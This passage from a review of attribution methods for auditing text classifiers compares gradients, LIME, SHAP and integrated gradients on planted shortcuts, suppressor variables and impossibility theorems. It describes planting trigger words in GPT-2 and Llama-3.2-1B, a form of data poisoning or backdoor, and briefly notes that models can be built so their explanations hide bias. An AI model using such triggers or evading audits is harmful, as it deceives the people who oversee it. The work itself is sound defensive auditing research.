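The two-token shortcuts imitate a behavior that other researchers had found in BERT classifiers trained on IMDB. When a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", these classifiers largely ignore the rest of the text. The "3" means nothing alone, and the order matters. Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens from these shortcuts into some ordinary texts without changing the label, to stop the model from treating any text with a strange token as special.

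Before testing any explanation, the researchers checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. They built test sets in which every text contained a shortcut that determined its label. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of these texts right, which shows that they had learned the rule. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. On ordinary test texts, training on the mixed data lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points or less on average, so the classifiers had still learned the real task.

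Two measures then describe how well a method finds the planted tokens. Precision at k looks only at the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision at k = average over texts of (planted tokens among the top k) / k

Mean rank is how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to reach all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other fortieth, its precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 40. The best possible rank for a pair is 2.

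### Results for BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues ran the test on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes tokens in sequence. Each cell in the table gives precision at k for SST2, IMDB and Toxicity, in that order. They applied integrated gradients to the network's raw score, before its conversion to a probability. They ran LIME with 3,000 samples and replaced each removed word with the token for unknown words.

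| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: gradient norm | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT: integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT: integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
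| BERT: LIME | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM: gradient norm | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 |
| LSTM: LIME | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |

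The gradient norm was almost perfect on BERT, scoring 0.99 or more on seven of the nine datasets, while gradient times input missed the planted token in many texts. The order was reversed on the LSTM, where gradient times input found every single-token shortcut and the gradient norm stayed close to 0.5 on all the two-token shortcuts. An auditor who took the best method for one model and used it on the other would have been using one of the worst.

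LIME is the only method in the table that found nearly all the single tokens on both models, but it did much worse when the shortcut had two parts. On BERT and the Toxicity data, its precision for tokens in context was 0.59 and its mean rank was 77. It typically ranked one of the two tokens near the top and the other far down, so someone reading the top ten words would notice something odd but would not learn the rule. The gradient norm on BERT had a mean rank of 2, the best possible, for every two-token shortcut.

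These figures come from one training run per classifier, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the reversal between the two models is far larger. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because the network has connections that carry a signal past its layers unchanged, but they did not test this.

### Why small settings change the ranking

In an earlier experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, gradient methods looked useless for this purpose. With a single token planted in SST2, the methods ranked that token first in only 12 to 13% of texts. Bastings and colleagues trace the failure to how Pezeshkpour's team turned each gradient into a score. They wanted a signed score, so they took the mean of the slopes rather than the norm, which has no sign. But large positive and negative slopes cancel in a mean. If a token's slopes are 3 and −3, their norm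 is about 4.2 but their mean is 0, so the mean can make a token with a strong influence look irrelevant.

When Bastings and colleagues tested BERT on the same dataset and kind of shortcut, replacing the norm with the mean lowered precision from 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.43. That is still three times the accuracy that Pezeshkpour's team reported, so other differences between the experiments must account for the rest of the gap between the two results.

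For integrated gradients, the baseline matters most. With single tokens on BERT, a baseline of padding tokens gave a precision of 0.79 on SST2 and 0.28 on IMDB, while a baseline of mask tokens gave 0.71 and 0.99. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score lowered precision with the mask baseline on Toxicity from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps between the baseline and the input instead of 100 made almost no difference.

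With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gave the same results on BERT as gradient times input, to two decimal places on all nine datasets. A likely reason, which Bastings and colleagues do not discuss, is that BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before the first layer, so changing a vector's length has little effect on the output. Both methods measure the effect of such a change, because the line that integrated gradients follows between the input and a zero baseline changes only the lengths of the vectors.

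LIME's precision depends on the number of samples and on how it removes words. For single tokens with BERT on Toxicity, precision rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. For tokens in context on SST2, it was 0.88 when LIME replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 when it deleted them. The unknown-word token probably works better than the mask token here because it appears when BERT is trained on the task, while the mask token does not. Deletion, the LIME package's default, was slightly better than either placeholder for the two-token shortcuts on IMDB, so the best choice also depends on the texts.

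Sometimes an explanation is wrong because of a bug in the software. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand so that they knew which inputs had no effect on the prediction. DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, gave these inputs large scores when run with Captum, a popular library of explanation methods, because Captum applied a correction step to the wrong output. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error from 62.9 to zero.

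### Planted words in decoder-only language models

Most language models developed since BERT and the LSTM are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. They classify a text by predicting a label after a prompt that contains the text.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more natural shortcut in GPT-2. They replaced actors' names in film review excerpts so that one "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. Changing about 72 reviews, or 0.3% of the training set, was enough to create a strong bias. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the bad actor's name, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the good actor's name. With 1% of the training reviews changed, the model misclassified every review that contained the actor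 associated with the opposite label.

Eshuijs and colleagues put either the bad actor's name or a random name into the same 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores each explanation method gave the names. This is a stricter test than checking whether the planted token ranks highest, because a method that scores all names highly will fail it. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients, regardless of the shortcut's frequency.

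Eshuijs and colleagues also propose a new method, head-based token attribution. Attention heads are parallel units that carry information between tokens. The method computes how much evidence for a label the most influential heads take from each token. It ranked the names about as well as LIME and left a wider gap between the scores of biased and neutral names. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. But the idea came from studying how GPT-2 processes these same planted names, so the test favours the method, which may do less well on other kinds of shortcut.

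Lee and colleagues tested the methods that Bastings and colleagues had left out. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to answer any prompt containing the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. This is a test of text generation, not classification, but the cause of the output is equally clear. They trained two versions, one of them much more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on a set of maths problems to 8%, from about 50% for the original model. The scores below are roughly the trigger word's share of all positive attribution, so 1 means that no other token received any:

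| Method | Aggressively trained version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley values from random orders | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Occlusion, the simplest method, did best. One word fully determined the response and no other word could replace it, so removing that word gave a clear result. LIME may still have scored the trigger higher than any other token in a long prompt, even with a share of 0.367. The gap between the two Shapley methods is more worrying, because both approximate the same quantity. An auditor's choice of approximation can matter as much as the decision to use Shapley values. The more accurate Shapley method took about ten times as long as the other methods.

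The results for the milder version are the most relevant to real bias. That model behaved normally on other prompts, and every method gave the trigger less than a tenth of the attribution.

Some of what Bastings and colleagues found carries over to decoder-only models. Integrated gradients was weak on BERT and in both of these tests, and the gap between the two Shapley methods is another case of a technical choice changing the result. Bastings and colleagues also advise preferring the gradient norm, but neither test on decoder-only models included it. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's weights, so nobody outside the company can do it for a model available only as an online service. Occlusion and LIME can still be used there if the service returns probabilities.

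### Tests without a planted word

Other recent work measures faithfulness on ordinary texts, where nobody knows which words drive the model. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation scores highest, removes the rest, and compares the model's output with its output for random token sets of the same size. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so these two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the signal and beat 92% of the random sets.

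Basu and Chakraborty tested two kinds of explanation, one based on gradients and one on attention weights, with seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the explanation did worse than random choice. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for generic words, because a high score for "a" or "the" could reveal a shortcut or be an error of this kind.

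The result also depended on how the other tokens were removed. For one Llama model on natural language inference, the attention-based explanation beat random sets 86% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 43% of the time when they were replaced with tokens from other texts. For a Qwen model on the same data, both figures were about 77%. Agreement between two removal methods is therefore better evidence than a high score from one.

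Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a measure that others had used to compare explanation methods. The measure keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives higher scores keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients. On the test of whether the kept words preserve the model's output, random scores beat six of the seven real methods. The seventh, Huang and Chan's own, did better than random scores and kept 62 words.

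Huang and Chan compared eight methods with random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, after rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the words. No single method was best at identifying words that are enough to preserve the output, and most beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. For Mistral on SST2, random scores beat all eight methods at identifying words whose removal changes the output. Without knowing which words drive the output, it is hard to tell whether the methods or the measure caused these results. This is the main reason to plant a shortcut.

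### How closely a planted token resembles a generic word

A planted token such as "#0" is easy to find because it always determines the label, while most natural links are weaker. In the inference data that Ravuru and Srivastava analysed, the odds ratio between "never" and contradiction is only 2.86. Eshuijs and colleagues varied the strength of the link. When each actor's name appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews, and 80% of those reviews were in the matching category, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A bias of that size can harm people without dominating any single prediction, and the results for the milder Llama model suggest that attributions may barely reflect it.

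The classifier also learns everything about a new token from the planted texts, whereas it learned the meaning of a word like "never" or "host" from many other contexts. Actors' names are closer to real generic words in this respect. Bastings and colleagues note that their procedure works with existing words too, as long as no training text contradicts the rule.

Natural shortcuts also come in groups. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested and RoBERTa on six, and a header line in the newsgroup posts contributes several words at once. In the fake-news corpus, the bias involved a news agency's whole style. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared explanation methods on Llama-3.1-8B and found that several standard ones did well when the evidence was in one short passage. All of them did much worse on IMDB reviews, where the evidence is spread over many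 words. The paper reports its own proposed method as the exception.

Every text in Bastings and colleagues' test sets contains a shortcut with a known number of tokens, but an auditor doesn't know whether a text contains a shortcut or how many tokens it has. Their precision figures measure how often a method finds a shortcut word, but not how often it would wrongly flag a word in a text without a shortcut. The random names in Eshuijs and colleagues' test partly address this problem. An auditor can go further by training a copy of the classifier with an ordinary word as the shortcut, at a low frequency and with some counterexamples, and comparing its explanations with those of an unmodified copy.

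## Why can an explanation look convincing and still mislead?

An explanation can mislead an auditor by giving a high score to a word that the classifier does not rely on in the way the score suggests (a false alarm), or a low score to a word that drives the prediction (a miss). Without a planted shortcut to check against, wrong scores look the same as right ones.

### Disagreement between methods

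The clearest warning sign is that explanation methods disagree about the same prediction, as they did about "eastwood" in the film review sentence that Bastings and colleagues used. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, measured the overlap between five explanation methods. They used DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, to sort medical abstracts into five categories, and explained one correctly classified abstract from each. For every pair of methods, they took the 20 highest-scoring tokens from each and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. The average ranged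 from 0.34 for an abstract about a tumour, equivalent to sharing about 10 of the 20 tokens, to 0.17 for one in a broad "general" category, equivalent to sharing about 6. With only one abstract per category, these results illustrate disagreement between methods but can't show how common it is.

Explanation methods can also agree on a word that the classifier doesn't rely on. For an abstract about a blood pressure drug, the words that the methods had most in common included "parameters", which could appear in almost any medical paper. The classifier may really rely on this word, or the methods may share a flaw. SHAP and LIME, which both remove words at random, agreed with each other more (0.31 on average) than SHAP did with a method based on attention weights (0.19), so methods of similar design can repeat the same mistake.

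Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribute many disagreements between explanations to differences in what the methods compute. Each method needs a definition of what it means for a word to be absent, a reference text to compare with, or a rule for which altered texts count as close to the original. They conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually the wrong question, but this is too forgiving for an audit. There is a definite answer to whether the output would change if a particular edit removed the word, and a score that implies a different answer will mislead the auditor.

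Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets and found that models with the same predictions can receive different attributions, mainly when the models are of different types. Both attributions may be accurate, since two classifiers can reach the same answers from different words. An auditor therefore cannot explain a simpler stand-in and assume that the result holds for the classifier in use.

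### False alarms from random sampling

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP work from random selections of words, so two runs on the same text can produce different lists of important words. If several words have similar weights, which of them the auditor sees depends on chance.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and counted how often it selected each word. One classifier told posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time, and Zhang and colleagues took these sensible-looking words as a sign that the model was credible. For another post, LIME selected mostly uninformative words for the same classifier. For posts about Christianity and atheism, LIME could select different words on different runs.

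Two words in the stable list, "sternlight" and "netcom", probably came from someone's name and email address, like "keith" and "caltech" in the atheism posts. Sternlight is a surname, and Netcom was an internet provider. If so, LIME had found a shortcut the classifier was using, but the explanation misled readers because the words looked relevant to cryptography. Repeating a run shows how much of a result is due to chance, but not whether the classifier has learned the right thing.

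Repeating LIME also does not correct a bad setting. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data with eight numerical features, in which a decision tree divides the examples into six groups and three features decide the label within each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the groups and missed those that decide the label within the group. When they made LIME's sampling range ten times narrower for one of these groups, it found the right three features. With the wider range, an auditor could run LIME 100 times and get much the same wrong answer. The kernel width plays a similar role for text, so an auditor has to vary the settings as well as the random samples.

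### False alarms from texts that nobody would write

Most explanation methods run the classifier on altered texts, with gaps or placeholders that it has usually not seen in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain the danger with an extreme case. Suppose that a BERT classifier learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and that an explanation method replaces the word with the mask token. The mask token never appears in the training data for this task, so the output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of the final layer. Here are invented outputs from two training runs:

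| Probability of "positive" | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "film" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mask token | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Score of "excellent" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Score of "film" | 0.00 | −0.40 |

Both classifiers treat the real words identically, but in the second run "excellent" seems to matter little and "film" looks like strong evidence of a negative opinion.

To see how much the choice of replacement matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on SST2, then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in five ways. They treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of less familiar input. Accuracy fell least when they blocked the model's attention to the removed tokens or replaced them with the mask token. On SST2, replacing tokens with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using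 the mask token did, and deleting them lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

Averaging over words that a language model proposed for the gaps was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. A fluent replacement can change the correct label, so accuracy may drop even if the new text is natural. The result therefore doesn't necessarily count against fluent replacements like those in *LIME-LLM*.

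As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but most of its tokens removed. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the apparent quality of explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words that LIME scored highest lowered a standard BERT model's confidence by 52 points on average, but lowered the confidence of a model trained with the shortened copies by only 36 points. Part of the apparent effect of important words can thus be a reaction to unusual input. The remedy suits developers better than outside auditors, because the retrained model may rely on different words from the original.

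Neural models can also be very confident about meaningless fragments. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Given a passage, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Anyone who treated the remaining word as the reason for the answer would conclude that the model relied on "did".

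These models predate BERT, but the pattern held across three tasks. On SNLI, an average of 1.5 words of the hypothesis remained. Human accuracy on the entailment pairs fell from 76% with the full hypothesis to 28% with the shortened one, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. When people had to choose between these shortened texts and texts with random words removed, they picked each about equally often.

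In one SNLI example from Feng and colleagues, the model still answered "contradiction" when only "dancing" remained of the hypothesis. They attribute such predictions to overconfidence on unfamiliar input, which would make the answer an arbitrary reaction to a fragment. But the wording of an SNLI hypothesis alone often gives away the label, so the model may instead have learned to link "dancing" with "contradiction". The fragment alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

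### False alarms from words that cancel noise

A score can describe the model accurately and still lead readers to the wrong conclusion. This can happen with a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical link to the label but improves predictions because it helps the model remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Typical blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

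The same thing can happen with words. Suppose a company wants to find the complaints among its emails. Every complaint uses the word "refund" once, and other emails never use it in their own text. Half of the complaints and half of the other emails also end with a standard footer that contains the phrase "refund policy". This gives four equally common kinds of email:

| Email | Count of "refund" | Count of "policy" | Difference |
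|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint, no footer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complaint with footer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other, no footer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other with footer | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier that subtracts the count of "policy" from the count of "refund" gets every email right. No classifier could exceed 75% accuracy using "refund" alone, because an email with one "refund" is as likely to be a complaint as not.

When an auditor deletes "policy" from the last kind of email, the output rises from 0 to 1, so occlusion gives the word a score of −1 for the complaint category. Half of the emails with "policy" are complaints, and the classifier labels exactly that half as complaints, but the score suggests it has learned that emails mentioning the word are not complaints. If the auditor deletes the whole footer, the output stays at 0 because both words disappear together.

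Deleting this word changes the output, so the model uses it. But the word does not predict the label in the data, where its odds ratio is 1. A model can depend on a word that has no correlation with a category, just as it can ignore one that correlates strongly.

The word "policy" can still cause errors. A customer who writes "I know your policy, but I want a refund" uses "policy" and "refund" once each, and the classifier misses the complaint. An auditor should report that the classifier relies on "policy", but removing the word from the training emails would make the classifier worse.

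A suppressor can even have a larger weight, in absolute value, than the informative feature. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the label affects only one of two features. The noise in the informative feature has standard deviation s₁, the noise in the unrelated feature has standard deviation s₂, and the two have correlation c. The best linear model gives the unrelated feature −c · s₁/s₂ times the weight of the informative one. If c = 0.8 and s₁ is twice s₂, the unrelated feature's weight is −1.6 times that of the informative feature.

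*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for explanation scores when suppressor variables are present, and shows that several methods give suppressors non-zero scores when the features are correlated. Keeping only the highest-ranked features typically does not solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and plain gradients among the affected methods. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier benchmark on simulated data, also found that many popular methods did poorly. These results come from simple artificial data, so they do not show how often words act as suppressors in real text classifiers.

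Haufe and colleagues also criticize tests that delete the highest-scoring features, because such a test would confirm a suppressor's score. That confirmation is correct for an auditor who wants to know what a model relies on. The error is to read the score as evidence that the model has learned a link between the word and a category.

### A benchmark of gendered sentences

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) measured how much of an explanation's total score goes to words with no link to the label. They took 1,610 sentences about people from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books and made a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The classifier had to identify the version.

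Wilming and colleagues made two datasets by changing gendered words in sentences. In one they changed every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In the other they changed only the words that refer to the grammatical subject, which gave "He touches the heart of his Aunt". This second task is harder because "Aunt" remains and can confuse the classifier. Each dataset has 4,830 sentences, 966 of them for testing. The three versions of a sentence differ only in the changed words and some verb forms, so the researchers treat the changed words as the correct explanation.

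Their measure is called mass accuracy:

MA = Σ s_j · h_j

Here s_j is the score of word j, rescaled so that all scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and h_j is 1 for a changed word and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first two of four words are the changed ones and the scores are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0.1. The mass accuracy is then 0.9, even though the second changed word scored 0. The measure penalises false alarms but hardly penalises misses. This is deliberate, because a classifier may need only one of the changed words.

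BERT's attention layers combine the tokens' vectors, known as embeddings, and pass the result to a classification layer. Wilming and colleagues trained different parts of the model to see how pre-training, BERT's general training on large amounts of text before any particular task, affects explanations. "Fine-tuned" parts start from their pre-trained values, and "retrained" parts start from scratch. The last row shows a small model with one attention layer and no pre-training.

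| Model | Embeddings | Attention layers | Classification layer | Accuracy, all words changed | Accuracy, subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ZS | fixed | fixed | fixed | 65.2% | 56.6% |
| BERT-C | fixed | fixed | retrained | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| BERT-CE | retrained | fixed | retrained | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| BERT-CEf | fine-tuned | fixed | retrained | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| BERT-CEfAf | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | retrained | 99.7% | 98.8% |
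| OLA-CEA | retrained | retrained | retrained | 99.5% | 85.1% |

Wilming and colleagues then compared eight explanation methods with random scores and with a simple statistic that ignores the classifier, the covariance between each word's TF-IDF score and the label. Integrated gradients did best on the BERT models, with LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP also near the top, but no method matched the simple statistic. When only the subject had changed, most methods had a mass accuracy below 0.25, meaning that more than three quarters of the total score went to words they counted as irrelevant. In one sentence, gradient times input gave a high score to "she" for BERT-CE and to the name "Bella" for BERT-CEfAf.

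The embeddings clearly affected the explanations. When all gendered words had changed, explanations of BERT-CE and BERT-CEf had higher mass accuracy than those of BERT-C, although all three classifiers were at least 98.7% accurate. On the small model without pre-training, almost every explanation method did much better relative to random scores, and gradient times input nearly matched the simple statistic. Wilming and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained embeddings contain gender bias that affects the attributions.

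The benchmark can't fully separate a bad explanation from a biased model. Suppose "kitchen" gets a high score in a sentence about a woman. BERT may have learned to associate kitchens with women during pre-training, so the score correctly reveals a remaining bias. Or the classifier may ignore the word, and the score is a false alarm. Both cases lower the mass accuracy equally. Any difference between two methods on the same classifier must come from the methods. If one method gives different results for two BERT variants, the variants probably rely on different information, but gender bias need not be the cause. BERT-CEfAf also has fine-tuned embeddings, yet its explanations had lower mass accuracy than those of BERT-CE and BERT-CEf. The small model differs from BERT in size and depth as well as in pre-training.

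Wilming and colleagues also judge correctness against the data, counting a word as important only if it is statistically linked to the label. A perfectly faithful explanation of a biased classifier would therefore score badly, and the best-scoring method is a statistic computed without the classifier. They present this as one of several goals of explanation and acknowledge that their criterion leaves out words that matter only in combination. This especially affects the subject-only task, where a good classifier must use the rest of the sentence to identify the subject. For an audit, the low scores are a reason to distrust a highlighted word until a test on the model confirms it, but they do not measure how often such a highlight is wrong about the model.

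### Missed words

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, because nothing odd appears on the auditor's screen. A common cause is redundancy. Suppose a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.9 for atheism if "posting" or "host" is present, and 0.2 if neither is:

| Words present | P(atheism) |
|---|---|
| posting and host | 0.9 |
| posting only | 0.9 |
| host only | 0.9 |
| neither | 0.2 |

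Occlusion gives both words a score of 0, as it did for the earlier classifier that needed only one of them, even though deleting both lowers the probability by 0.7.

Shapley values avoid this miss by splitting the 0.7 equally, giving each word 0.35. A linear formula fitted with equal weight on all four rows produces the same scores, with an intercept of 0.375. But deleting either word alone would not change the probability, and a score of 0.35 does not predict that. The formula also gives the full text an impossible probability of 0.375 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.075.

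LIME's proximity weights can make it miss both header words again. In a text with only these two words, the version with both removed has a proximity weight of about 0.0003 at the default kernel width. The formula then has to fit only the three rows where the output is 0.9, so it gives both words weights near zero. The problem is smaller in a longer text, because LIME also samples versions that lack both header words but keep many other words.

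When more words are redundant, even a strong shortcut looks weak. If any one of seven header words is enough to raise the output by 0.7, each has a Shapley value of only 0.1. A shortcut spread over a whole house style, like that of the Reuters articles, could therefore go unnoticed among dozens of small scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot capture some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can. In the example of "posting" and "host", the pair would get a score of 0.7. The auditor still has to decide which words belong together. This is easy for a header line but much harder for a writing style.

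A word's score can also depend on which other words are in the text. Feng and colleagues shortened a question about which company won a free advertisement by repeatedly removing the least important word. At one step, "advertisement" was the most important word, but after the next removal it was the least important. A single set of scores describes the model's behavior around one exact wording, and a slightly different wording might have led the auditor to focus on another word.

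A low score on an important-looking word can be accurate. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", a gradient-based method gave "Broncos" the lowest score, although the passage names two teams that practised in different places. When Feng and colleagues removed the team's name, the model kept its answer. They point out that the explanation was right and the model was at fault, because it had neglected a word it needed.

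Someone can also build a model so that its explanations hide a bias.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software or more samples would remove some of these errors. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that others are unavoidable for a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions that each use a single feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

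The theorem is about a user who looks at a feature's score and tries to infer how the model behaves when that feature changes by up to δ. For example, the user may want to know whether the output responds to such changes at all. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability of reporting none when there is none. Bilodeau and colleagues count the worst case over all models that the user might face, and prove that

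specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the feature be the number of exclamation marks, treated as continuous, with a baseline of 0 and a text that has 10. By completeness, the feature's score must equal the output at 10 minus the output at 0. Suppose one model's output rises from 0.2 at 0 to 0.9 at 3 and then stays flat. The score is 0.7, although changing the count from 10 to 9 or 11 does not change the output. Suppose another model's output is 0.5 at 0, falls to 0.3 at 8, and climbs steeply through 0.5 at 10 to 0.7 at 12. The score is 0, although small changes near 10 change the output sharply. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the text fixed and changes it further away until the score takes any desired value.

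The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user cares about, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for continuous features and say that it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for whole words. It fits integrated gradients better, because they work on the continuous numbers in a token's vector.

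A worst-case result also does not show how the methods perform on typical models. For a simple family of random polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the score is wrong in 25% to 50% of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of which contained text, and tested whether the scores identified features that the output was sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

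Several things remain possible. All the methods in the study recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and the plain gradient reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a user can learn what a model does by running it repeatedly on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a range δ. With n random queries there are no false alarms, and the probability of detecting the effect is

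1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Testing one suspected feature directly takes few queries. For L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries have a 92% probability of detecting the effect. Searching through combinations takes far more, and Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for ten features that may act together. An explanation can save work by suggesting which few words to test.

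## How can an auditor confirm that a classifier relies on a word?

The simplest check is to delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again. *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for the Python library eli5, which includes a version of LIME, demonstrates this on a 64-word post about kidney stones. A classifier that sorts posts into four newsgroups gave the medical group a probability of 0.995. After the words "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech" were removed, that probability fell to 0.376, and the classifier assigned the post to the group on Christianity.

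The classifier clearly relied on some of these six words, but the test doesn't show which. "Kidney" might account for most of the drop, while the generic words "recall" and "tech" might contribute nothing. The deletions also removed an eighth of the post, so an auditor would need to know how much deleting eight other words lowers the probability.

Deleting a word can also seem to confirm that a classifier relies on it when the classifier relies on only part of it. The eli5 tutorial includes a second classifier that uses runs of four or five characters instead of words. A word-based explanation of this classifier looked sensible and fitted fairly well, but only the first part of "medication" influenced the output. Deleting the whole word would have seemed to confirm the explanation, although other words that begin the same way might have the same effect on the output.

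### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets for testing explanations, turned deletion into two scores. Here m(x) is the classifier's probability for the category it predicts for text x, and r is the set of words that the explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

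High comprehensiveness means that the prediction weakens without the words. Low sufficiency means that the words alone nearly preserve it.

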